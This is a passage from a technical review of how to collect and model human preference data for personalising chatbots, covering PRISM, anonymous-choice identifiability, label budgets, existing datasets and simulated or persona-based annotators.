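The evidence on whether interviews improve prediction is indirect, because neither PRISM nor PRISM-X interviewed anyone. The closest equivalent is the short description of ideal chatbot behaviour that each PRISM participant wrote in the survey. For PRISM-X, GPT-4o combined this description with the person's demographics, conversations and choices into a profile. Some participants talked to a model given their profile, while others talked to one given only their demographics. The differences between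 the two were minimal.

Participants also preferred two models trained on PRISM's comparisons to the models that relied on a profile or demographics. One used everyone's preferences together, and the other, which also adapted to each person's own, was only marginally better. These results do not isolate the value of the written descriptions, because the models that relied on them were not trained on PRISM's comparisons. The profiles were also two years old by then, and a good interview might have produced more detail than a few sentences in a survey.

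*LiteraryTaste*, a smaller study that Chen and colleagues cite, found a similar result for creative writing. It compared 60 readers' stated preferences with their choices between 100 pairs of texts, and the stated preferences were of limited use in modelling the choices.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that participants viewed personalisation more favourably when it relied on their judgements or stated preferences than when a system inferred what they wanted from demographics, chat history or a psychological profile. That is a reason to ask people what they want, even if their answers add little accuracy. The findings on length suggest asking about particular responses. An interviewer could show Ben the prayer and the secular reply and ask what would have to change for him to prefer the secular one. His answer would probably be more useful than a score for how much he values empathy.

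## How many judgements per person and per prompt, and what they can reveal

Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair of responses favour A and 40% favour B, and each label comes from a different anonymous person. At least three different populations could have produced this result. In the first, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the second, everyone wavers and chooses A 60% of the time. In the third, nobody has a preference, and everyone clicks whichever response appears first, which is A 60% of the time.

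A developer would want to treat these populations differently. Personalisation would help the first a great deal, but not the second, where people don't differ from each other. In the third, either response will do. The table shows which further data would distinguish the three populations.

| Data collected | Fixed camps | Everyone wavers | Everyone picks the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per person | 60% choose A | 60% choose A | 60% choose A |
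| Two labels per person, same order both times | 100% choose the same response twice | 52% | 100% |
| Two labels per person, order swapped | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| One label per person, with a tie option | No ties | No ties | All ties |

The 52% is the chance of choosing A twice ($0.6^2$) plus the chance of choosing B twice ($0.4^2$). Repeating the question in the same order doesn't distinguish the third population from the first. Swapping the order does, and so does recording the order, because everyone in the third population chose whichever option they saw first. The tie option works only if indifferent people use it, and someone who clicks without reading may not.

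Asking more people doesn't help distinguish the three populations. If 10,000 people each label the pair once, the share choosing A gets very close to 60% in all three. Overlap measures how much people disagree, but finding out whether the disagreement lasts requires more than one label from the same person.

### What anonymous choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much anonymous choices leave undetermined. They count a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and define three quantities for each pair of responses:

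- $\mu$, the average of these values over everyone
- $\tau$, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance between people's own long-run averages
- $\alpha$, the share of responses that express no preference

Suppose people with no preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. Anonymous choices then determine $\mu$, but they only set limits on the other two:

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

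With a 60/40 result, $\mu$ is 0.2, so $\alpha$ could be anything up to 0.8. At 0.8, 20% of people always choose A and the other 80% have no preference and split evenly by chance. A larger dataset or a better algorithm cannot rule this out, because the labels would look the same for any $\alpha$ in that range.

The population that always clicks the first response breaks the fair-coin assumption. If the developer doesn't know how undecided people choose, they may not even be able to tell which response more people prefer. For example, 40% of people might prefer B, 20% might prefer A, and the other 40% might have no preference and click A because it comes first. The labels would favour A by 60 to 40, although twice as many people prefer B. Showing each response first half the time would fix this case, but it would not help if undecided people tend to pick the longer response.

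Two labels from the same person determine $\tau$, and a tie option determines $\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that determining all three quantities requires both. They also show that $\tau/2$ equals the chance that two different people disagree minus the chance that one person gives two different answers. This difference is 48% minus 0% for the fixed camps and 48% minus 48% for the waverers.

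Repeating a comparison with the same people can show whether their disagreement persists only if their tastes stay the same and their second answer doesn't depend on the first. If someone remembers choosing A and chooses it again to be consistent, the disagreement will look more persistent than it is. The developer should also randomise the order of the responses again for each repeat, or a habit of clicking the first response will look like a lasting preference.

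Annotators may keep disagreeing because they hold different values, but also because they understand the instructions differently. A tie can also mean several things, including that the person couldn't decide or refused to answer.

A single pair can need many labels. In one of the paper's simulated settings, its formula guarantees the right conclusion 95% of the time with about 9,000 repeated labels and 36,000 single ones. Such guarantees are very conservative, and the simulations used 512 single labels and at most 64 of every other kind. Even that is too many to collect for every prompt in a dataset, but a developer can pool repeated labels from many prompts to estimate how much of the disagreement lasts overall.

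### Whether three responses are better than two

Researchers use "ternary preferences" in two senses. *TODO* (2024) uses the term for a choice between two responses with a tie as the third possible answer, while Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use it for a choice among three responses.

The grieving user from earlier could receive one of three replies: a prayer, secular comfort or a list of counselling services. In one hypothetical population, nobody cares how religious the reply is. In another, half the people strongly want a religious reply, half strongly want a secular one, and both halves rank the list second. Each population splits 50/50 on any two replies a developer compares.

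The difference appears when people choose from all three replies. A third of the indifferent population picks the list, because they are equally likely to pick each reply. In the divided population, if each step along the scale from secular to religious is worth 3 points of score, only about 5% pick it, because most people like another reply much better.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that this works in general. One choice among at least three responses from each of a very large number of anonymous people is enough to determine how preferences are distributed in the population. The result needs several assumptions:

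- A person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as length or religiousness, and choices follow the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several options.
- The features vary freely enough across the responses to separate one preference from another.
- Very extreme preferences are rare enough (common distributions such as the normal satisfy this).
- The prompts and responses that people see do not depend on their preferences.

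PRISM does not satisfy the last assumption, because participants wrote their own prompts. After the first turn, they also saw only responses from the model they had rated highest. Community Alignment's fixed opening prompts fit the assumption much better.

The "necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle holds only when each person gives a single anonymous label. The paper shows that choices between two responses also work if the same person makes enough of them, on pairs that differ in enough ways. The number needed grows with the number of features in the reward model. The proof also assumes that the developer knows the probability of each choice, whereas a real label records only one choice.

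In a test with simulated users, offering a third response helped modestly. Each user had one of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. An algorithm inferred the types and trained a model for each. For the two opposite types, the models picked the preferred answer 58% of the time after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after two-way choices. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices, at 63% against 65%. Models trained with the true types known reached 71–77%. A choice from three options contains more information than a choice from two, which may explain some of the gain.

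Even with enough data, this method reveals only how preferences are distributed, not which user has which preference.

### Recovering the average, with and without response times

A developer who knows nothing about a user might give them the response with the highest average score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous choices cannot determine even the ranking of responses by average score, because a count of choices gives little information about how strong each preference is.

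The researchers give the example of three equally common types of reader choosing a summary. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The long and short summaries each have an average score of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer compares most often. They found that changing this could change the ranking for 306 of 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions.

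If the dataset links just two labels by the same person, a developer can estimate how much preference strengths vary and partly correct DPO. With a label from every type of user on every pair, a developer can find the correct average, but the researchers' method for doing so learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. When they tested it on HH prompts with three simulated types, the reward model agreed with the true average 93.9% of the time, up from 89.6% with standard training. To build the training data, they kept drawing new judgements for each pair until all three types agreed, but real annotators with fixed, opposing preferences would never agree, however many times they were asked.

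Response times offer a way to recover the average score difference without linking any labels. If each person in the fixed camps picks their favourite 99% of the time, about 60% of labels still favour A, as among the waverers, but the average score difference in favour of A is 0.92 in the camps and 0.41 among the waverers. Under the model in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, people in the camps would also decide in less than half the time the waverers take.

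The estimator turns each choice into a positive or negative number whose size depends on how long the choice took. These numbers average out to the population's mean preference, even if every person makes only one choice. The calculation requires an estimate of how much evidence people want before they decide, which comes from the response times themselves. It relies on the assumption that this threshold is the same for everyone. If the threshold varies, the estimator can't distinguish a cautious person with a strong preference from a hasty person with a weak one.

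The only real data in the paper come from 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The researchers compared their estimate with the average of the preferences they had fitted to each participant separately. With 5,000 choices, their estimate had a similarity of 0.998 to this average, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. Ignoring the times already gave 0.993–0.994, which left little room for improvement.

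Chatbot responses would be a harder test because they take much longer to read than two sums of money. Someone comparing a 356-word answer about necklaces with a 53-word one spends most of the time reading. The paper discusses how to allow for time not spent deciding, but reading time varies with the person and the text. Someone who clicks without reading would also appear to have a very strong preference. A developer could reduce the effect of reading time by starting the clock after the annotator finishes reading.

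### Dividing a fixed number of labels

Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 labels. Every design has to satisfy

$$\text{prompts} \times \text{people per prompt} = \text{people} \times \text{labels per person} = 12{,}000$$

There are therefore two separate trade-offs. More people per prompt means fewer prompts, and more labels per person means fewer people.

The next table shows the second trade-off, assuming that each person chooses their preferred style, such as short answers, 70% of the time, and that the developer infers each person's preference from the majority of their choices.

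| People | Labels per person | Chance of identifying a person's preferred style | Expected members of a 2% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 | 70% | 240 |
| 2,400 | 5 | 84% | 48 |
| 600 | 20 | 97% | 12 |
| 120 | 100 | Over 99.9% | 2 or 3 |

For this purpose, collecting 100 labels per person instead of 20 gains almost nothing and loses most of the minority. But the table's figures hold only if every comparison is between a short answer and a long one. If only one in five is, only four of the 20 labels help identify the preferred style, and the chance of identifying it falls to 78%. A developer who wants to learn several tastes from ordinary prompts therefore needs more labels per person than the table suggests.

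The best number of people per prompt depends on what the developer wants to know. With one person per prompt, the 12,000 labels cover the widest range of subjects, which helps a model handle new ones, but no two people judge the same responses. With two people on each of 6,000 prompts, the developer can estimate the average disagreement rate to within about 1 percentage point, but learns very little about any particular prompt. With ten people on each of 1,200 prompts, the developer can estimate the share who prefer response A on an evenly split prompt, with a margin of error of about 31 points. Reducing this to 10 points takes about 100 people per prompt, which leaves only 120 prompts.

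One reasonable compromise is to ask 600 people for 20 labels each:

- 14 labels on prompts that nobody else sees, which covers 8,400 prompts
- 4 labels on shared prompts, which puts ten people on each of 240 prompts
- 2 repeats of the person's own shared prompts, in a newly drawn order

Each person then makes 18 different comparisons, and the developer gets 1,200 repeated labels, which also serve as a quality check. If two different people disagree 40% of the time on the shared prompts, and the same person answers a repeated comparison differently 15% of the time, then inconsistent answers account for 15 of the 40 percentage points and lasting differences between people account for the other 25.

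Research on evaluating models often favours covering more items over collecting more ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that also favours covering more items when the budget is large, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons. Neither paper is about measuring personal preference, and ranking several systems doesn't require knowing who disagreed with whom.

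Even within evaluation, the best number of raters per item can depend on whether the analysis accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the number that best detects a difference between two systems. On DICES, by one measure of error, that number rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for this behaviour. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20.

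*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to the rest. Its models' predictions of how much ratings would vary correlated moderately with the actual variation. But the models often underestimated the variation on items where people took opposite sides, which are the items a developer most wants to find.

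Another option is to start with two people per prompt and add eight more wherever they disagree. This misses half of the evenly split prompts, because two people chosen at random will agree on such a prompt half the time. The prompts judged by ten people will also be more divisive than average, so a developer who wants an overall disagreement rate should have ten people judge a random sample of prompts, whether or not the first two disagree.

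### What existing datasets can show

| Dataset | Size | People judging the same item | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1 | Score for each response |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Choice of one response from four |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | 4 | Choice between two responses, or a tie |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | Score for each response |
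| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 60 to 70 | Safety rating |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123, or 104 after quality checks | Safety rating |

PRISM is good for studying individuals, but its participants did not judge a shared set of prompts. The median participant made 19 comparisons, though these are less informative than comparisons on 19 separate questions would be. Kirk, Liu and colleagues report that conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so about 71% of the comparisons come after the first turn, when both responses are from the same model. These comparisons can reveal some preferences, but the two responses often differ very little.

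Community Alignment has longer histories, with a median of 67 comparisons per person, and includes prompts that several people judged. Prompts with at least ten annotators account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or about 11% of the total. Ten people are enough to show that a prompt is divisive, but too few to measure the split precisely.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompt, excluding DICES because it covers only safety. This is hard to reconcile with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which also have several annotators per prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already used that feature of both datasets to study diverging preferences. In their conclusion, Zhang, Milli and colleagues make the narrower claim that Community Alignment is the first to combine several annotators per prompt with written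 explanations.

In DICES, far more people judged the same items than in the other datasets. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people rate conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of the conversations. For DICES-350, all 123 US raters judged every conversation, and the researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

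Each of the 350 conversations in DICES-350 has 104 ratings, so researchers can test what a smaller panel would have missed. Many datasets rely on panels of three to five. If 60% of the raters call a conversation safe, the majority in a random panel of five will call it unsafe about 32% of the time. Because everyone rated the same conversations, researchers can also compare any two people across all 350. But the ratings concern safety, so they don't show which of two answers someone would prefer to receive.

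### Releasing individual labels

A dataset with overlap loses much of its value if its creators publish only a summary, as happened with the first version of HelpSteer2. A mean score of 3 from five annotators could come from five 3s, or from two 1s, one 3 and two 5s. Xu and colleagues call for releasing individual labels, partly so that other researchers can train models on the whole spread of preferences and study cases where people have no preference.

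If a dataset includes only the number of votes for each response, readers can see how much people disagreed on each prompt but can't link one person's choices across prompts. A six-to-four split on every prompt could come from the same two groups each time or from groups whose members change. A useful release therefore includes annotator IDs, along with the order in which the responses appeared, which labels are repeats, and any ties.

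If privacy rules out publishing a full history, a developer could publish pairs of labels from the same person, with a new random ID for each pair. These pairs are enough for the correction that Shirali and colleagues propose, and they make it much harder to reconstruct one person's views, but they can't be used to personalise a model.

### Choosing questions for a new user

A new user won't answer 67 comparisons before a chatbot becomes useful. Active question selection reduces the number by choosing each question based on the user's previous answers. To do this, it uses information about how earlier annotators' preferences vary, which requires a dataset that links each label to its annotator.

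The algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues use to find types of annotator includes a step that can also estimate a new user's type. It multiplies how common each type is by the probability that a person of that type would have given the user's answers so far. Suppose half of users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and each chooses their preferred length 90% of the time. After one choice of a short answer, the chance that the user prefers short answers is 90%. After two, it is nearly 99%. If the second choice is a long answer instead, the chance returns to 50%.

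The best next question is one whose answer would probably differ depending on which of the remaining possibilities is true. Suppose a developer wants to learn three independent tastes, for length, format and tone, each as in the example above. If every question tests one taste, and the developer moves on to the next taste once the odds reach 81 to 1, settling all three takes about seven questions on average. If the developer instead picks questions at random from a pool in which only one in five tests any of these tastes, the average rises to more than 36, because many questions would reveal nothing about these tastes and others would test one that was already settled.

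The saving also depends on describing each user with only a few numbers. Fitting a reward model with thousands of separate weights per person would require at least as many varied comparisons from each person. If existing annotators' preferences are mostly mixtures of a few common patterns, a new user's answers only have to determine that user's mixture.

This is also the main weakness, because someone whose tastes don't fit any of the patterns will be matched to the nearest one. A user who wants a prayer from a specific religious tradition may be assigned the general "religious" type if no annotator shared that preference. More questions of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, so the system should occasionally include questions that the existing patterns don't cover, and let users say directly what they want.

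Adaptive questions also make the answers harder to reuse. People who seem to like short responses will get different questions from everyone else, which breaks the assumption that the questions do not depend on people's preferences. A developer who also wants to use the answers to study the population can, as a simple precaution, ask every new user the same two or three questions first.

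## Assigned criteria and simulated annotators

Finding real conflict takes many annotators, and a developer can't be sure in advance that they will disagree about anything useful. The developer can instead tell annotators what to prefer. If one must choose the answer a child would understand and another the answer only a specialist would follow, they will disagree about nearly every pair, and the developer will know why. The annotator can also be a model, which makes labels cheap. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this when they had GPT-4o label responses as more traditional or more secular. But the data then contain only the conflicts that someone thought of, and the labels may not reflect anyone's actual preferences.

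### Six criteria in three opposed pairs

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, built an early dataset of this kind from six criteria.

| Quality | One criterion | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school pupil can easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
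| Style | Friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

They took 10,000 prompts from an existing dataset. For each criterion, the open model Tulu-30B wrote two responses that were supposed to meet it, and GPT-4 picked the one that met it better. The researchers then added a neutral response and a negative one, which gave the reward model four comparisons per prompt:

- the positive response that GPT-4 picked over the other positive one
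- a positive response over the neutral one
- a positive response over the negative one
- the neutral response over the negative one

GPT-4 decided only the first of these. The researchers fixed the order of the other three because earlier work had found that training only on pairs of positive responses gave less robust results in reinforcement learning. A reward model trained only on pairs of friendly replies has little chance to learn how low to score a rude one.

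Each simulated user has one criterion from each of the three pairs, so there are eight kinds of user. Jang and colleagues tried two main ways of serving them. Their own method trains a separate model for each criterion, then averages the weights of the three models a user needs. The alternative, a prompted multi-objective baseline, trains one model on all eight combinations, with the user's criteria written into the prompt. Averaging scales better because, with ten opposed pairs, 20 models would be enough to cover all 1,024 combinations.

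### How the ranking changed with the judge

The researchers compared the methods on 50 prompts for each of the eight kinds of user. The judge decided which of two answers better met each of the user's three criteria, and the answer that won on more criteria won overall. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others, leaving out ties.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by 24 crowdworkers |
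|---|---|---|
| Merged models | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Prompted multi-objective baseline | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Imitating the answers GPT-4 picked | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Criteria in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Starting model | 44.0% | 42.4% |

The merged models came first when GPT-4 was the judge, but the crowdworkers put the prompted baseline first. In direct comparisons, the merged models beat that baseline 53% of the time according to GPT-4 and 44% according to the crowdworkers. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 400 verdicts (50 prompts for each of eight kinds of user) and so has a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points.

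GPT-4 and the crowdworkers differed more on the method that only puts the criteria in the prompt. GPT-4 chose it over ordinary RLHF 62% of the time, while the crowdworkers did so only 47% of the time. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would have concluded that prompting was clearly better than ordinary RLHF.

Both judges assessed success by the simulated users' criteria, so the results show how well a method can produce an unfriendly answer on request, but not whether anyone wants one. *FaST* (2025) released two new datasets with preferences based on the same three qualities, but replaced "unfriendly" with "impersonal", which a real user might ask for.

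### What built-in conflict can test

Other researchers simulate users without written criteria. *PersonalLLM* (2024) collects several good responses to each of about 10,000 prompts and builds its users from existing reward models. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), ten reward models score eight responses to a prompt, and each simulated user is a random set of ten weights that add up to 1. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten scores, and the user prefers the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

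In the most varied setting, almost all of a simulated user's weight falls on a single reward model, so there are only about ten kinds of user. These users differ in the ways reward models do, which may not be how people differ. Two users may also judge different pairs of responses, since each compares the responses that they rate best and worst.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much disagreement such datasets contain. It compared them with TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, using labels from TL;DR's five most active annotators.

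| Dataset | Annotators | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often each annotator agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 6 assigned criteria | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

In the Personalized Soups data, the majority vote matches each annotator's choice little more than half the time, so personalisation could improve accuracy a great deal. In TL;DR, the majority label matches each person's choice at least 81% of the time, which leaves room for an improvement of at most 19 percentage points. Some of that remainder is probably due to inconsistency that no method could predict, which simulated annotators don't have by construction.

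Dong and colleagues found that personalisation methods differed in performance by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. A dataset with assigned criteria is therefore useful for finding methods that can't learn conflicting preferences at all, but poor for estimating how much real users would benefit from the others.

### Invented people

A persona gives the simulated annotator a whole profile instead of a single criterion. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) invented 1,586 people whose demographics roughly follow those of the United States. They started from the Census Bureau's records of individual respondents, which show realistic combinations of traits, and had GPT-4 remove about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent. They then added personality scores, core values and quirks, and GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle.

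The prompts are 3,868 opening questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classified as controversial. Castricato and colleagues matched them with personas at random, so unlike in PRISM, a question's topic is unrelated to who is asking it.

To make each comparison, GPT-4 answers a question without seeing the persona's profile, then rewrites the answer to suit the persona. The researchers assume that the persona prefers the rewritten answer. When they had GPT-4 play the persona and choose, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time, but GPT-4 had also written both answers. Each persona has 100 pairs for training and 100 for testing, which makes 317,200 pairs across all personas.

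These pairs contain less conflict than one would expect from their number. Suppose a religious persona and a secular one both ask about assisted dying, and each prefers the answer rewritten for it to the generic answer. The data contain no comparison in which the secular persona rejects the religious persona's rewrite. A reward model could therefore score well by ranking any rewrite above the generic answer, without learning which persona prefers which rewrite. A developer could fix this by having each persona also judge the answers written for other personas.

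Castricato and colleagues checked the role-play with 80 human participants who were also playing roles. Four people imitated each of 20 personas and answered ten questions. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8. This shows that GPT-4 and people have similar ideas of how, say, a retired farmer would choose, but agreement would also be high if they shared an inaccurate stereotype of retired farmers.

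### Survey answers turned into comparisons

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues built the PLURAL dataset from real people's stated values, recorded in the Integrated Values Survey's interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. The first release contains about 500,000 comparisons and covers 20 countries, with 100 people from each chosen to match the survey sample by sex, age and education.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the survey into 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 about what people ought to do. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. They reasoned that such answers don't show what an AI system should recommend. But religious attendance might be one of the better clues to whether a grieving user would welcome a prayer.

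The language model that writes a person's scenarios receives their demographics and their answers to one group of questions at a time. A second step expands the matching and contrasting responses into chatbot-style replies. Three models share the work so that no single model's tendencies dominate.

To test how much information the conversion preserved, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% using the generated comparisons, against 20% by chance. The distances between people within each country also stayed close to those in the survey. The conversion therefore loses some information but preserves differences between people from the same country.

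Survey answers also worked better than invented personas in a direct test. With the same generation process and number of examples, training on PLURAL brought a model 18.1% closer to India's profile in the GLOBE study of managers, compared with 7.0% for training on data from invented personas. However, closeness to a national average can't show whether either method represents individual Indians.

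The human evaluation, which asked what was typical of a country, has the same limit. Of its 176 evaluators, 104 compared the PLURAL-trained model with the original one, and the other 72 compared it with the model trained on Community Alignment. Evaluators picked the PLURAL-trained model over the original 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan, but only 58% in Brazil, which was not clearly above chance. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the two models differed most.

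Training removed much of the variety that the data had kept. The models Agarwal and colleagues trained with DPO for different countries preserved about 18% of the variation between those countries' real profiles, while supervised fine-tuning preserved 30%.

### Comparing simulations with the people they imitate

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) points out that most successful simulations reproduce how people behave in general. Personalised alignment instead needs each simulated annotator to choose as a particular person would, and to differ from other simulated annotators where the real people differ.

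PRISM-X tested this directly, using participants who had already filled in PRISM's survey. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, values and description of an ideal chatbot, and had it rank the same four models that person had ranked. GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations in one version of the test, and held its own conversations with the models in another, before ranking them. For comparison, the researchers checked how well each person's ranking matched that person's own scores from the same session. The right-hand column converts the study's rank correlations into the share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

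| Source of the ranking | Picks the person's favourite model | Puts two models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | About 56% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40% | About 61% |
| The person's own scores | 69% | About 79% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human ones. But that correlation is based on only four models, and the version given the real conversations still reversed the top two. Individual mistakes can cancel out in an average, so a developer who checks only the average won't notice them.

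Some of the mistakes came from the order of the options. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, while people ranked the first best 24% of the time and the last 29%. If two simulated annotators see the same responses in different orders and both favour whichever comes first, the dataset will record a disagreement that has nothing to do with their profiles. Asking each simulated annotator twice, with the order swapped, would expose this bias.

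Within each type of conversation, the simulated users' writing also varied far less than the real participants' writing, especially when the subject was emotional wellbeing. The simulated users rarely raised abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, and they tended to repeat details from their profiles word for word. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared real and simulated opinions about designs and similarly found that simulating one person at a time produced the explanations least like real ones, with repetitive wording and little variety of meaning.

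### Who is hardest to simulate

A person's past choices may be a better guide than a profile. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare responses to conversations from HH, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator made 100 judgements on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The researchers then gave models up to eight of an annotator's judgements and had them predict some of the others. In some versions, the models also received a log of the annotator's clicks or the annotator's spoken reasoning, recorded while they watched a replay of their session.

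| Information given to the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The person's earlier judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and a log of clicks | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and spoken reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |

These are averages over four models and different numbers of examples. The researchers' recommended setup, one model with eight examples and reasoning, reached 58.1% and 55.8%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Examples from the right person helped more than examples from somebody else, so the models did learn something about the individual.

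On average, the models' predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the label each person used most often. On the 20–23% of items where someone disagreed with the majority, the models were right 36–37% of the time. A random guess among the three options would be right 33% of the time, and a majority vote, as He and colleagues point out, would never be right.

Accuracy also varied between people, ranging from 39% to 66% on helpfulness when averaged over all the setups. People who often disagreed with the majority were harder to simulate on both tasks, and people who often answered "neutral" were harder to simulate on helpfulness. A developer who replaces annotators with simulations will therefore tend to lose the minority preferences that a personalised dataset is supposed to preserve.

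He et al. used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and PRISM-X used GPT-4o with a fairly simple role-play prompt. Current models are much more capable and may do better. Still, *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a comparison of 45 models in which even the strong ones were not consistently reliable at simulating groups of people.

### Sending human labels where simulation does worst

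If simulation is accurate for some people but not others, a developer can use simulated labels for most comparisons and buy human labels where they help most. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, developed a method for this called welfare-aware preference acquisition.

Suppose $N$ people could each judge $M$ pairs of responses. For person $i$ and pair $j$, a model predicts the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that the person prefers a particular response, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if they really do and 0 if not. The developer buys a set $S$ of real labels and keeps the predictions for the rest. Let $e_{ij}$ be the expected squared error of a prediction, and let $R_i$ be the pairs for which the developer has not bought person $i$'s label. The utility for person $i$ measures how accurately the finished dataset represents them:

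$$e_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y_{ij} - \hat p_{ij})^2\big], \qquad U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j \in R_i} e_{ij}}{M}$$

A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the person does prefer that response and 0.81 if they prefer the other. A label that the developer has bought costs nothing. Total welfare combines the utilities of everyone:

$$J(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, h_\rho\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big), \qquad h_\rho(u) = \begin{cases} u^{\rho}/\rho & \text{if } \rho \neq 0 \\ \log u & \text{if } \rho = 0 \end{cases}$$

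The weights $w_i$ let a developer give priority to a chosen group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. The parameter $\rho$, which is at most 1, controls how much more a gain counts for people the dataset represents poorly. At $\rho = 1$, a gain counts the same whatever the person's utility. At $\rho = -5$, a small gain for someone with a utility of 0.75 counts about 59% more than the same gain for someone at 0.85.

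The developer has to choose before seeing any real labels, so the method estimates each prediction's error using three larger models. If their average prediction is $\hat\mu_{ij}$, the estimated error is

$$s_{ij} = \hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})^2 + (1-\hat\mu_{ij})\,\hat p_{ij}^2$$

The method repeatedly picks the comparison that would add most to estimated welfare, then updates that person's estimated utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible selection according to the estimates.

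The next table shows the utilities, multiplied by 100, for a collection of 77 African personas, with labels for 20% of the comparisons. The priority group is a random tenth of the personas. In the last row, this group has double weight and $\rho$ is −5.

| Labels bought | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random 20% | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
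| Chosen by the method, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Chosen by the method, with priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Random labels remove about a fifth of the total error, as expected, while the method removes nearly half with the same number of labels. Most of the benefit to the worst-represented personas comes from finding bad predictions, since the equal-weight version helps them slightly more than the version with priorities.

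Ding and colleagues then used DPO to train models on the mixed labels for four collections of personas. They compared these models with two baselines, one trained only on predicted labels and the other only on true labels. With priorities, the method recovered 75–86% of the average gap between these two baselines using 20% of the true labels, while the best competing method recovered 50–59%. The advantage was only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 100, which suggests the whole gap was about 1 or 2 points. Changing the priorities made even less difference after training. In the two collections where the researchers tried four settings, no measure of utility for the training personas changed by more than 0.13 points.

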